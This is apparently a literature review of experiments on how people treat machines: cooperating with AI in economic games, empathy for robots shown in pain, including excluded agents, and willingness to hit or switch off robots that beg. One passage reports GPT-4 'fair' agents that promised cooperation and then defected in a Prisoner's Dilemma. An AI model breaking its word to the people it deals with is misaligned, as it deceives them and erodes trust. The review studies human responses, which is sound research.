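The researchers then let players spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Rewards alone and punishments alone both increased contributions, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could use both. People who thought they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as though testing how little they could get away with. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this. That explanation involves prudence more than guilt, and Makovi and colleagues stress that they arrived at it only after seeing the data.

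"Disappeared" is also a bit too strong. The 95% range for the remaining gap ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens, so a penalty of 2 tokens is still possible. The gap closed partly because players who believed they were playing with humans contributed slightly less with both tools than with one, though that decrease may be due to chance.

### A fair AI that sometimes breaks its word

Most machines in these studies couldn't talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to create agents that exchanged messages with their partners before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 1,152 participants, mostly Chinese university students, played ten rounds with a new partner each time. In half of the experiment, they knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

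The researchers gave each agent one of three personalities. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner, selfish agents looked after themselves, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest but slightly favored their own. Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less with cooperative and selfish agents.

People exploited the cooperative agents even though these agents kept their promises. This matches what Karpus and colleagues found with a silent AI, and shows that polite conversation doesn't protect a machine from exploitation. Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, usually to avoid risk or ending up behind, yet participants cooperated with them the most. Participants may have respected a machine that resisted exploitation, but they may also have been responding to something else about the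 fair agents, such as their messages.

Whether fair agents remove the machine penalty depends on how one defines it. Participants rated them as more cooperative, trustworthy and likeable than the human partners in the experiment. A human who behaved as well as a fair agent might have received more cooperation than the average human did. If so, the penalty still exists, and the agents' good behavior offsets it. Comparing fair agents with humans who behave identically, as Makovi and colleagues did by changing only the label, would show whether the penalty remains.

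There are also signs of a penalty against machines in how people treated their promises. Participants more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents than with humans, but they also broke these agreements more often. So although cooperation rates were equal, people were less honest with the agents.

Participants attributed as much agency to fair agents as to humans, but less experience, meaning the capacity to feel. People can evidently cooperate with a machine as much as with a human without thinking that it feels as much. Wang and colleagues didn't ask about guilt, but their participants' strongest reason for cooperating may have been conformity, since the best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how much they thought other participants did.

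People may cooperate more with newer chatbots. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while chatting with GPT-5.2, and cooperation was high. But cooperating can be the most profitable strategy in a repeated game, so this doesn't show that people have become more reluctant to exploit a machine when doing so is profitable.

### Paying to punish an unfair algorithm

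People also react when a machine takes advantage of them. Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*), studied how people punish machines and whether punishment makes them feel that justice has been done. According to Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, the more than 6,000 participants got as angry at unfair machines as at unfair humans and retaliated just as often, even when doing so left them worse off.

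It seems odd that people paid to punish an algorithm, since losing money doesn't hurt it. In Eng and Yam's first study, people did get less satisfaction from punishing a machine than from punishing a human, but later studies reproduced only some of these results. People felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine responded to its punishment, for instance by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers. A promise of fairer offers suggests that the punishment worked as a message. A machine that sounds hurt may satisfy a wish to make the offender suffer. Hearing the machine sound hurt made people feel better about the punishment, though one might have expected it to make them feel guilty.

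This fits the asymmetry de Melo and Gratch described, in which people mind falling behind a machine as much as falling behind a human, but mind getting ahead of a machine less. People seem to see machines as moral agents, which can do wrong, more readily than as moral patients, which can be wronged. But angry participants may have had the algorithm's designers in mind, and guilty ones may have been thinking of its owner.

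People don't always judge machines as harshly as they judge humans. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving when told how the AI had learned its bias from past data. Unlike the participants who paid for revenge, these people were judging unfairness to others, not to themselves. Another difference is that discrimination by a loan officer suggests prejudice, which people may not attribute to a machine, whereas a bad offer costs the recipient the same amount whoever makes it.

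## What do people feel when they see a robot hurt or left out?

A machine that loses points in an economic game shows no distress, but some robots cry out when a person hits them. People who watch this become upset, though usually less than when they watch a human in pain. People also make an effort to include a machine that another player ignores. In both cases someone else mistreated the machine, so they have little to feel guilty about. They can also be upset without believing that the machine suffers. People's brains respond to pain in cartoons too, and some viewers call their own sympathy for a robot irrational.

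### A toy dinosaur that cries

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. In one video a person treated Pleo kindly, and in the other a person tortured it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there were 40 viewers, and that Pleo purred and babbled during the friendly interaction but cried and made choking noises during the abuse. The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal, measured by skin conductance. After watching it, they reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and expressed concern for the robot.

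Some participants had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but this made no difference. The study had no human victim, so it doesn't show how these reactions compare with reactions to a person in pain. The unpleasant noises may also have caused part of the rise in arousal.

A follow-up used brain scans to compare reactions to a human, a robot and an object. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*, 14 people watched videos of someone treating each one affectionately or harshly. The object, a green box, was a useful control because beating a box is aggressive too. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) reports that people responded less strongly to violence against the robot, Pleo, than to violence against the human. The right putamen, a brain region involved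 in processing emotion, was more active when the victim was human.

Other accounts of the follow-up emphasise the similarities. Smithsonian Magazine says the brain shows the same patterns for robots as for humans, and *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* reports similar activity in the amygdala, the insula and part of the frontal lobe. Both accounts could be right, since a robot might affect some regions as much as a human does and others less. But a study of 14 people could easily miss a real difference.

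### A knife and a robot's finger

In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) used electrodes on the scalp, which measure the timing of brain responses much more precisely than scanners do, though they are worse at locating them. Fifteen students looked at photographs of a human or robot hand, taken as if the hand were the viewer's own. Half of the pictures showed a painful accident, such as a knife cutting a finger, and the other half showed the blade a short distance from the hand.

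From 350 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, only the human hands produced a clear response to pain. From 500 to 650 milliseconds, the painful pictures produced a stronger response than the harmless ones, and this effect did not differ significantly between human and robot hands. The researchers concluded that people empathise with robots much as they do with humans, but that the process starts more weakly.

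Both parts of this conclusion are uncertain. When Suzuki and colleagues directly compared the earlier brain responses to human and robot pain, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079), and they advise caution about it. They found no difference in the later responses, but a study of 15 people may have missed a small one. The students' ratings of the pictures afterwards did differ, with injuries increasing the pain they perceived and their own discomfort more when the hand was human.

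The later response may also reflect working out that a picture shows something painful. The students occasionally had to judge whether a picture was painful, so they had a reason to look for signs of injury. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier research in which this response shrank when people weren't paying attention to the pain. Michiteru Kitazaki, one of the researchers, told Inverse that the response takes time to develop and is therefore "not contagious or automatic empathy".

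The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human hand, which may have made it easier to empathise with. Ionta (2020) tested whether resemblance matters by scanning people's brains while they saw painful or harmless touches to an adult's hand, a baby's hand, a puppy's paw and a robotic hand. One region, the right supramarginal gyrus, was more active for pain when the hand was human. Few people doubt that puppies feel pain, so this region seems to respond to how closely a hand resembles the viewer's own rather than to whether its owner can suffer.

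### Five days with Cozmo

People may react less when a robot seems to be in pain than when a human does because they have spent their whole lives with humans and almost no time with robots. To test this, Cross and colleagues lent each of 26 students a Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a small screen for a face, and asked them to play with it for at least half an hour a day for five days. Before and after, the students lay in a scanner and watched videos of Cozmo and of a woman. Each appeared to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation to the head, but the stimulation was fake and the woman was acting.

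Cross and colleagues relied on the fact that a brain region usually responds less to something it has just responded to. If people process robot pain and human pain in the same way, seeing a robot in pain straight after a human in pain should produce a weaker response. They predicted that this drop would be larger after the students had spent five days with Cozmo, but it wasn't. The students' ratings of Cozmo's pain and pleasure did not increase either. They also rated how much they felt they overlapped with the robot, as a person might with a friend, and the typical rating was 3 out of 7 both before and after the five days.

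The students rated each video from −5 (pain) to +5 (pleasure). Ignoring the sign, the typical rating was 3.9 for the woman and 2.6 for Cozmo, so they saw the robot's reactions as about a third less intense. But the researchers' choice of videos may explain this gap. In a pilot study, other people had rated the most painful human video at −4.75 and the most painful Cozmo video at −3.25, a similar gap. Cozmo expressed pain by rolling backwards, tilting its digital eyes and raising its lift arms, while the actor winced and clenched her teeth. A robot with a more expressive face might narrow the gap. The ratings also measured how much pain people saw, which isn't the same as how sorry they felt.

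The result is better evidence about short acquaintance than long relationships. Students spent an average of a little over three hours with Cozmo in total, and six of the 26 spent less than two. Only about 11% of the robot's behavior expressed a clearly positive or negative emotion, so students had few chances to see it act happy or upset. Someone who has lived with a robot for years might react differently.

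### Needles and newer studies

Most of these experiments showed people only one robot, but Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) used photographs of ten robot faces and ten human faces, each with and without a needle piercing it, in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*. They first asked 63 online workers to describe in a few words what each face was feeling. For faces with needles, the most common word was "pain", which the workers used 179 times for robots and 167 times for humans. They also described the robots as "broken" 35 times. The wording of the question implied that the robots felt something, so the answers can't show whether the workers believed they did.

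In the main experiment, 39 students rated how much pain each face was feeling on a scale from 1 to 5, while sensors on their foreheads tracked blood flow in the front of the brain. They rated human faces as being in more pain than robot faces, even without a needle, and the needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for both. In Suzuki and colleagues' study, by contrast, a cut raised the ratings more for a human hand than for a robot hand.

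The sensors detected no difference in brain activity between human and robot faces, but they also detected none between faces with and without needles. The first result is therefore poor evidence that people's brains treat human and robot pain alike, because this part of the brain showed no sign of responding to the pain at all.

Chin and colleagues cite a recent experiment with humanoid faces that found a difference in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in working out what others think and feel. Earlier studies had found differences in the putamen and, less clearly, in the timing of the brain's response. Because these studies used different methods and looked at different things, their results neither contradict nor confirm each other. People consistently rate robots' pain lower than humans' pain, but it is still unclear whether their brains respond to the two in consistently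 different ways.

### Robots and cartoon characters

People cry over characters in novels and films without believing that anyone is suffering or that the writer has wronged the character. Distress at a robot's cries may be similar, and some of the brain evidence supports this.

To find the brain regions that respond to others' pain, Cross and colleagues used the established method of showing their students *Partly Cloudy*, a short Pixar film in which an alligator bites the main character. Because these regions respond to a cartoon, the fact that they also respond to Cozmo can't show that people think a robot is really in pain. The same is true of the later brain response in Suzuki and colleagues' experiment. Suzuki and colleagues cite research that found this later response was just as strong for cartoon drawings of injuries as for realistic pictures, although an earlier response was weaker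 for cartoons.

If people respond to robots as they do to fiction, those who become most absorbed in stories might respond to robots most strongly. One part of Chin and colleagues' empathy questionnaire measured how readily people imagine themselves in the place of fictional characters. Scores on it had almost no correlation with how much pain people saw in the robots (0.08), and they did not predict brain responses. This counts slightly against the comparison with fiction, but the scores also had almost no correlation with ratings of human pain (0.03), so the questionnaire may just predict ratings of still photographs poorly.

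The mistreatment of Pleo also differed from the fictional alligator bites in the Pixar film because it really happened. Viewers who doubt that Pleo was in pain may still object to the cruelty they saw in the person, or to the destruction of an expensive toy. To separate these reactions, researchers could show the same scene to three groups and tell one that the robot is real, another that it is computer animation and a third that a hidden puppeteer produces its cries. If all three groups were equally upset, the performance of pain would be enough to explain their distress.

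### Distress without guilt

A few people who watched Pleo may have felt guilty about not objecting, but the researchers don't report asking them about it. Experiments in which people hurt a robot themselves are better suited to studying guilt.

A reaction to seeing pain may not be sympathy. Psychologists distinguish empathic concern, which is sympathy for the other person, from personal distress, which is one's own unease at seeing someone suffer. Concern makes people want to help, while distress alone may make them prefer to look away. In Chin and colleagues' study, people prone to personal distress showed a larger difference in brain activity between faces with and without needles, whether the faces were human or robotic, but empathic concern did not predict any difference. The researchers tested many combinations of sensors and questionnaire scores, so the result needs to be replicated,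 but it suggests that these experiments partly measure viewers' own discomfort.

People can also feel sympathy for a robot while thinking that their reaction makes little sense. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people described their reactions to videos of robot abuse. Some viewers dismissed the treatment of a spider-like robot because it couldn't feel pain, and one thought the people in the video were checking whether it could adapt to shorter legs. Yet many felt some sympathy for it, and they often called this surprising or illogical. Another robot made one viewer picture "a small child being bullied", so part of that viewer's distress may have been about the imagined child.

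A weak reaction is just as hard to interpret. Suzuki and colleagues note that medical training and racial bias both affect the brain's response to pictures of injuries. A surgeon who has learned to stay calm at the sight of a wound still believes that patients can suffer and be wronged. Similarly, people who react less to a robot's pain than to a human's may or may not think the robot matters less morally, so researchers have to ask them what they believe.

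### Passing the ball to an excluded AI

Researchers can also test whether sympathy leads people to act. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes a 2024 experiment by Jianan Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London, in which 244 people aged 18 to 62 played Cyberball, an online game of catch, with an AI agent and another human. The other human sometimes threw the ball to the agent a fair number of times and sometimes threw it only to the participant.

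When the other human ignored the agent, participants usually made up for it by throwing the ball to the agent more often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people did this just as they would for a human. But they relied on earlier studies for the comparison, because their own had no group in which the ignored player was human, so the tendency may be stronger or weaker for agents than for humans.

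The participants also had less at stake than people who play economic games with a machine. Sharing with an AI in the Trust game cost Americans 60 cents, and most of them refused. Cyberball players give up nothing by passing the ball, and passing may even make the game more enjoyable, since throwing a ball between two players soon gets dull.

Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* adds that participants felt more sympathy for the agent when the other human ignored it, but thought no worse of that human. In games where the ignored player is human, people tend to dislike whoever ignores that player. Participants seem to have felt sorry for the agent without believing that the other player had wronged it, perhaps because they thought anyone is entitled to prefer playing with a human.

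Younger participants were less likely to make up for the agent's exclusion, and older ones were more likely to see it as unfair. This may be because younger people have more experience with computer-controlled players and think of them as part of the game. Older people may also care more about including everyone, human or not. The experiment took place at a single time, so it can't show whether today's young people will become more inclusive as they age.

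### Are people polite to computers?

Zhou and colleagues argue that people included the agent "mindlessly", following a social rule out of habit without considering whether it made sense for a machine. This idea comes from 1990s research on computers as social actors. Reeves and Nass (1996) suggest that you will probably be kinder about a book if its author rings to ask your opinion than if a stranger does. They found that people are similarly polite when a computer asks about its own performance.

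The experiment, best known from a 1999 paper by Nass, Moon and Carney, began with a computer teaching Stanford students facts about American culture. It then tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students evaluated the computer on the same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. Heyselaar repeated this in the Netherlands in 2022, following the original scripts. These were the average evaluations, with higher scores being more favourable:

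| | Same computer | Different computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original study (20 students) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 2022 study (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The newer study was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original's size, but not a very small one. Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors. This contradicts the original researchers' claim that everyone responds to media socially, however much experience they have.

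However, when people rated a computer on that same computer, they were no less kind in 2022 than in the original study, but this time they were equally kind when they rated it on another machine. If they had stopped being polite, one might have expected the ratings on the first computer to fall towards 4.5. Heyselaar acknowledges that people may now assume that all computers share information online, in which case they could have been polite on both machines. Perhaps they also liked the lesson more than the Stanford students did.

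The early evidence was also mixed. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer they thought was human than they did with a computer interviewer. This is closer to the Zurich coin-toss results, in which people lied less when they reported to a human.

The politeness experiment's results may not carry over to newer machines, because its computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and avoided any hint of emotion. Pleo cries, and chatbots can say that they are hurt. Still, novelty could affect how people respond to these machines too. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable, believable and intimate with each conversation. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that people will include AI teammates more automatically as these agents become familiar. If younger people are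 more used to them, the age difference in Cyberball fits Heyselaar's view better.

### Does it matter what people believe about the robot?

In *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots*, Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) found that people included a robot in a ball game just as often after learning how it worked as they had before. Participants played a physical version of Cyberball, throwing a ball with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and with a person whom the researchers had told to leave the robot out. Participants then learned about iCub's mechanics and software and played again. If they had included the robot because they thought it minded being left out, learning how it worked should have made them less inclined to do so.

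This result is consistent with people including others out of habit. But participants may never have thought iCub had feelings, in which case the technical explanation could not have changed their minds about that. They may also have played the same way in the second game because they remembered the first.

In an earlier experiment by Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), participants played a ball-tossing game before and after watching a video meant to make them see the robot iCub either as an artificial system or as an agent with intentions. They were more inclined to include iCub after seeing it presented as an artificial system, regardless of what they already knew about technology. If people had included iCub out of concern for its feelings, the video presenting it as an agent with intentions should have had the stronger effect. Perhaps a robot with intentions seemed better able to look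 after itself, or made people uneasy. Intentions also concern agency rather than feeling, so a video that presented iCub as able to feel lonely might have had a different effect.

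## Will people hurt a robot or switch it off?

Most people will give a robot electric shocks, smash it or switch it off if a researcher tells them to, even when it begs them not to. But many hesitate, and when researchers in Germany let participants choose, 13 of 43 left a robot on after it begged them not to switch it off. Participants in these experiments do the harm themselves, rather than watching a video of someone else hurting a robot. Yet researchers have mostly recorded what participants did or how long they took, and have rarely asked about guilt.

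### Electric shocks for a robot

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but many participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues repeated the experiment with a robot in the stranger's place. They asked 20 students and employees of Eindhoven University of Technology to teach the robot pairs of words and raise the voltage by 15 volts after each mistake.

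As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and a synthetic voice said the shocks hurt and asked the participant to stop. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. All 20 continued to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied.

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. The difference between the two groups is too large to be chance, but they took part four decades apart in different countries, so they may have differed in other ways besides whether the victim was a robot or a human. The researchers also wrote that participants "showed compassion" for the robot, but they didn't measure compassion. Because every participant went up to the maximum voltage, we can't tell from the voltages whether some were more reluctant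 than others.

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated woman in a virtual room as the victim. All 34 participants knew she wasn't real. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her throughout, and she complained, demanded to stop and finally slumped forward in silence. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, without any protests.

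All 11 people who received only text gave all 20 shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. Three of the six who stopped early withheld only the last shock, after she had slumped. The researchers excluded another person who stopped after five shocks, so these figures may slightly understate how often people refused.

Some people stopped in Slater and colleagues' experiment, while nobody did in Eindhoven. The experimenters' instructions alone could explain this difference, because Slater and colleagues had the experimenter tell hesitant participants that they could stop whenever they wanted, while the experimenter in Eindhoven pressed them to continue. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people treat a virtual woman better than a robot.

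Slater and colleagues also looked for signs of stress. Average heart rate among people who could see the woman rose from 70 beats per minute beforehand to 78 near the end. When she failed to answer the second-to-last question, they typically waited 23 seconds before marking her silence as a mistake, compared with 7 seconds for people who couldn't see her. Eight of them read the question out again. Two people stressed the correct answers while reading the options, to help her.

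In interviews afterwards, participants said the experience had given them negative feelings. Some felt this way because they imagined the woman was real, so their distress may have been about an imagined person.

People who obey an order to hurt someone can still care about the victim. Those who tried to help the virtual woman while giving her shocks were clearly still attending to her. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) note that many critics dispute the traditional explanation of Milgram's results, which is that people under an authority stop attending to the victim.

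### Killing a robot with a hammer

In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), 25 design students spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The experimenter then told them that the robot hadn't evolved enough intelligence, handed them a hammer and instructed them to kill it before it could pass on its "genes". Some students had a robot that followed the light well, while others had one that wandered about because the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors.

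Students hit the "smart" robot 3.4 times on average and the "stupid" one 9.6 times. The researchers took this as a sign that a robot's intelligence affects how willing people are to destroy it. But the difference is barely statistically significant, and the number of hits is a poor measure of reluctance, because the students had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving. A reluctant student might tap the robot lightly many times, or hit it once, hard, to spare it suffering. A robot that wanders may also be harder to hit.

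The researchers had planned to time how long students hesitated before the first blow, which would have been easier to interpret, but a camera fault left them without the sound they needed.

Some students evidently disliked what they were doing. One said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and another called the robot "innocent". But Bartneck and Hu (2008) report in *Exploring the abuse of robots* that nearly everyone giggled or laughed in the few videos with usable sound, and they compare this to the nervous laughter of some of Milgram's participants. They may be right, but people may also have laughed because a solemn order to "kill" a toy is funny.

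### Switching off a robot that begs

Switching a robot off does less obvious damage than hitting it with a hammer. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) made switching it off feel more serious by telling participants that this would permanently erase the robot's memory and personality. The robot was an iCat, a talking cat with a movable face, that had just helped them with a puzzle game for eight minutes. Its suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy.

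When the experimenter gave the instruction over a walkie-talkie, the iCat began to beg. Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off, and its speech slowed down as they turned. All 38 people in the analysis did so, although nobody pressed them when they hesitated. These are the average times from the instruction until the robot was off:

| | Agreeable robot | Pushy robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
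| Clever suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so participants spent nearly all of this time before they touched it or while making up their minds. But each average comes from only 8 or 11 people, and times varied widely, especially for the clever, agreeable robot. The iCat begged in every version, so the experiment can't show how much longer the begging made people wait.

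Participants spent some of the delay talking to the robot. In an interview with KAZU (2013), an American public radio station, Bartneck recalled participants telling the robot that they were sorry but it had to be done, and then still not doing it. The apologies may reflect guilt, since wanting to apologise is one of the better signs of it, or they may be only politeness, as when people say sorry for squeezing past a stranger on a train.

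### A robot that says it is afraid

The Eindhoven participants knew from the start that they would have to switch off the iCat. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people did not expect to choose whether to switch the robot off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, thought they were helping to test a new algorithm. They spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

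An experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that some data had to be saved and that they could switch off the robot if they liked. Nao begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared that the light wouldn't come back. It stayed silent for the other 42. Thirteen of the 43 who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't.

The objection clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Based on 43 people, the share of similar students who would leave an objecting robot on could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%. Some participants may also have felt less free than the researchers intended. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the announcement 2.9 on average.

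Those who did switch off the robot took 10.0 seconds on average before their first attempt if it had objected, and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Horstmann and colleagues expected people to hesitate longest with a robot that had been friendly beforehand. For half of the participants, Nao had told jokes and talked about its tastes and its birthday, while for the others it had kept strictly to the task. The results were the opposite of what the researchers expected:

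| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst of fear from a businesslike robot confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. The times for this group varied so much that a few very slow people probably raised the average considerably. Nao's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on how many people left it on.

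The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on to explain why. Some gave more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid.
- Six didn't want to act against its will.
- Three said that they had been free to choose.
- Two wondered whether they could go on interacting with it.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong, such as operating it incorrectly.
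- One was surprised by the objection.

One 21-year-old man wrote that he would have "felt guilty" if he had done something to the robot against its will. This is anticipated guilt toward the robot itself, which is rare in this research, but he was only one person answering an open question. Others may have felt the same without using the word, or may have explained their choice in a way that made them sound kind.

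A robot's words may matter more than its looks. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), a small robot objected aloud to a participant's command. Initial results showed that people behaved much the same whether or not the robot was humanoid, and they didn't see significantly more agency in the humanoid one. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then found evidence that a protest needs words to work, but that the robot needn't speak them aloud.

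These experiments involved commands that a robot should object to. When it objects, people might back down because they take the objection as a warning that they have made a mistake, rather than out of concern for the robot.

### A toy robot called Frank

Before running a controlled experiment, Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tried an informal exercise. According to YES! Magazine's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), she had people name robots and play with them, then asked them to torture and kill the robots. Most people hesitated, but everyone had played with the robots first, so the exercise couldn't show why.

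In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug, an insect-shaped toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. One group first read that the robot was called Frank, that it was friendly and easily distracted, and that its favourite colour was red. Another group read about a nameless "object" that had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. A third group read nothing.

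People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank, 6.06 seconds before hitting the nameless robot with a history, and 3.53 seconds before hitting the robot without a story. So the name doesn't seem to have been essential to the longer hesitation. The evidence that either story made people hesitate longer is weak, because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which test only for differences in the predicted direction. A standard two-tailed test would put both results at around *p* = 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

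The effect was clearer when the robot had stayed still while people watched it. They took 6.45 seconds if they had read a story and 2.58 if they hadn't. When the robot had moved, they took 5.05 and 4.44 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the robot's insect-like movement, or that its simple wandering didn't live up to the story.

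To check whether people hesitated out of sympathy, the study also gave participants an empathy questionnaire. Those who scored high on empathic concern hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 for those who scored low. Personal distress didn't predict hesitation. In Chin and colleagues' study, however, personal distress predicted brain responses and empathic concern didn't. Perhaps concern matters more when people decide what to do, and distress when they can only watch.

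### What does hesitation measure?

Some of these people may have hesitated because they didn't want to break something expensive. Bartneck and Hu consider this explanation for the hammer experiment, since a cleverer robot looks more costly. They also suggest that people may have seen the robot as "sort of alive". The two explanations are hard to separate, since a robot may seem expensive because it is lifelike.

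Darling and colleagues argue that the robot's cost can't fully explain their results, because it gives people with more empathic concern no special reason to hesitate. If those people were simply more careful with other people's property, they should have hesitated longer with every robot. But among people whose robot stayed still, empathic concern went with longer hesitation only if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37, against −0.12 without one). Cost is an even less likely explanation for why people left Nao on, because pressing the off button wouldn't break anything, and the experimenter had shown them the button and invited them to use it.

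Surprise is a better explanation for long delays. Both surprise and curiosity fit the slow reactions to the businesslike robot. Nao's objection delayed people who were keen on technology but had no clear effect on people who weren't. Horstmann and colleagues think the enthusiasts may have waited to hear what it would say next. But only one of the 14 people who left the robot on mentioned surprise. Delays and refusals may therefore reflect different things, and refusal may be the better evidence of concern.

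People may also have left Nao on just because it asked. People often do what a stranger politely asks without thinking about the stranger's welfare, and 1990s research found similar habits with computers. The six people who mentioned Nao's will might have been following such a habit, or might have believed they owed it some respect. Researchers could test whether the request alone is enough by having the robot ask to stay on for a mundane reason, such as an unfinished update. If as many people agreed, the robot's apparent fear would have little additional effect.

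None of these experiments shows that people felt guilty. Bartneck and colleagues measured the voltage people gave a robot, how many times they hit one and how long they took to switch one off, while Slater and colleagues measured stress. Darling and colleagues asked people why they had hesitated, and one participant described having "sympathy" for the robot, but the researchers didn't ask people to rate their guilt. Horstmann and colleagues came closest by asking how strong participants' scruples were about switching Nao off. The average was 39 on a scale from 1 to 101, and answers varied very widely. But people can have scruples about doing something, do it anyway and feel fine afterwards.

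Horstmann and colleagues also gave participants the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard questionnaire whose list of feelings includes "guilty", but they didn't analyse the answers in their paper. The most useful answers would come from the 30 people who tried to switch off the robot after it had begged them not to. Even those answers might understate guilt because, as in the economic games, the people who would have felt worst probably didn't do it.

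### Children in a shopping mall

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, by Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, describes how children in Osaka, unprompted, persistently got in a robot's way, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. According to Darling's IEEE Spectrum article, *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot was a remotely operated Robovie 2 in a shopping complex. It politely asked anyone blocking its path to step aside. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

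Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had abused the robot. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% described it as human-like and 13% as machine-like. Half thought their behavior caused it stress or pain. Most had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing.

So people can believe that a robot suffers and hurt it anyway. For some children, the apparent suffering may have been part of the appeal, since a robot, unlike a lamp post, reacts when someone kicks it. But a child who has just kicked a robot may tell an adult that it feels pain because that seems like the right answer. The researchers also interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the results can't show whether children who left it alone were more likely to think it could suffer.

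Children can be gentler. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test by the radio show *Radiolab*, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a talking furry toy) upside down. They willingly kept the doll upside down but quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children worried that they were hurting it even though they knew it was a toy. Unlike the children in the mall, they had an adult watching and no group of friends to impress.

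A robot's reaction can also discourage abuse. Nishiwaki and colleagues gave a robot three ways of showing anger and tested them on children in a laboratory. "Furious" anger made the children obstruct the robot less often, but quiet anger and scolding did not. If the children had felt sorry for upsetting the robot, scolding might have worked too, so the furious anger may simply have frightened them.

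Adults attack robots as well. A drunk man assaulted a security robot in a parking lot in Mountain View, California. Horstmann and colleagues cite a field trial in which some people who came across a Nao robot in a semi-public place were rude to it, while others were polite or concerned. These reports show that abuse happens but not how common it is, because the news rarely covers people who leave robots alone.

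### Will anyone step in?

The researchers in Osaka found that children mostly abused the robot when they were in groups and no adults were nearby, and used this finding to program the robot to escape. It estimated its risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people around it were taller than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it headed for a more crowded area or a taller person.

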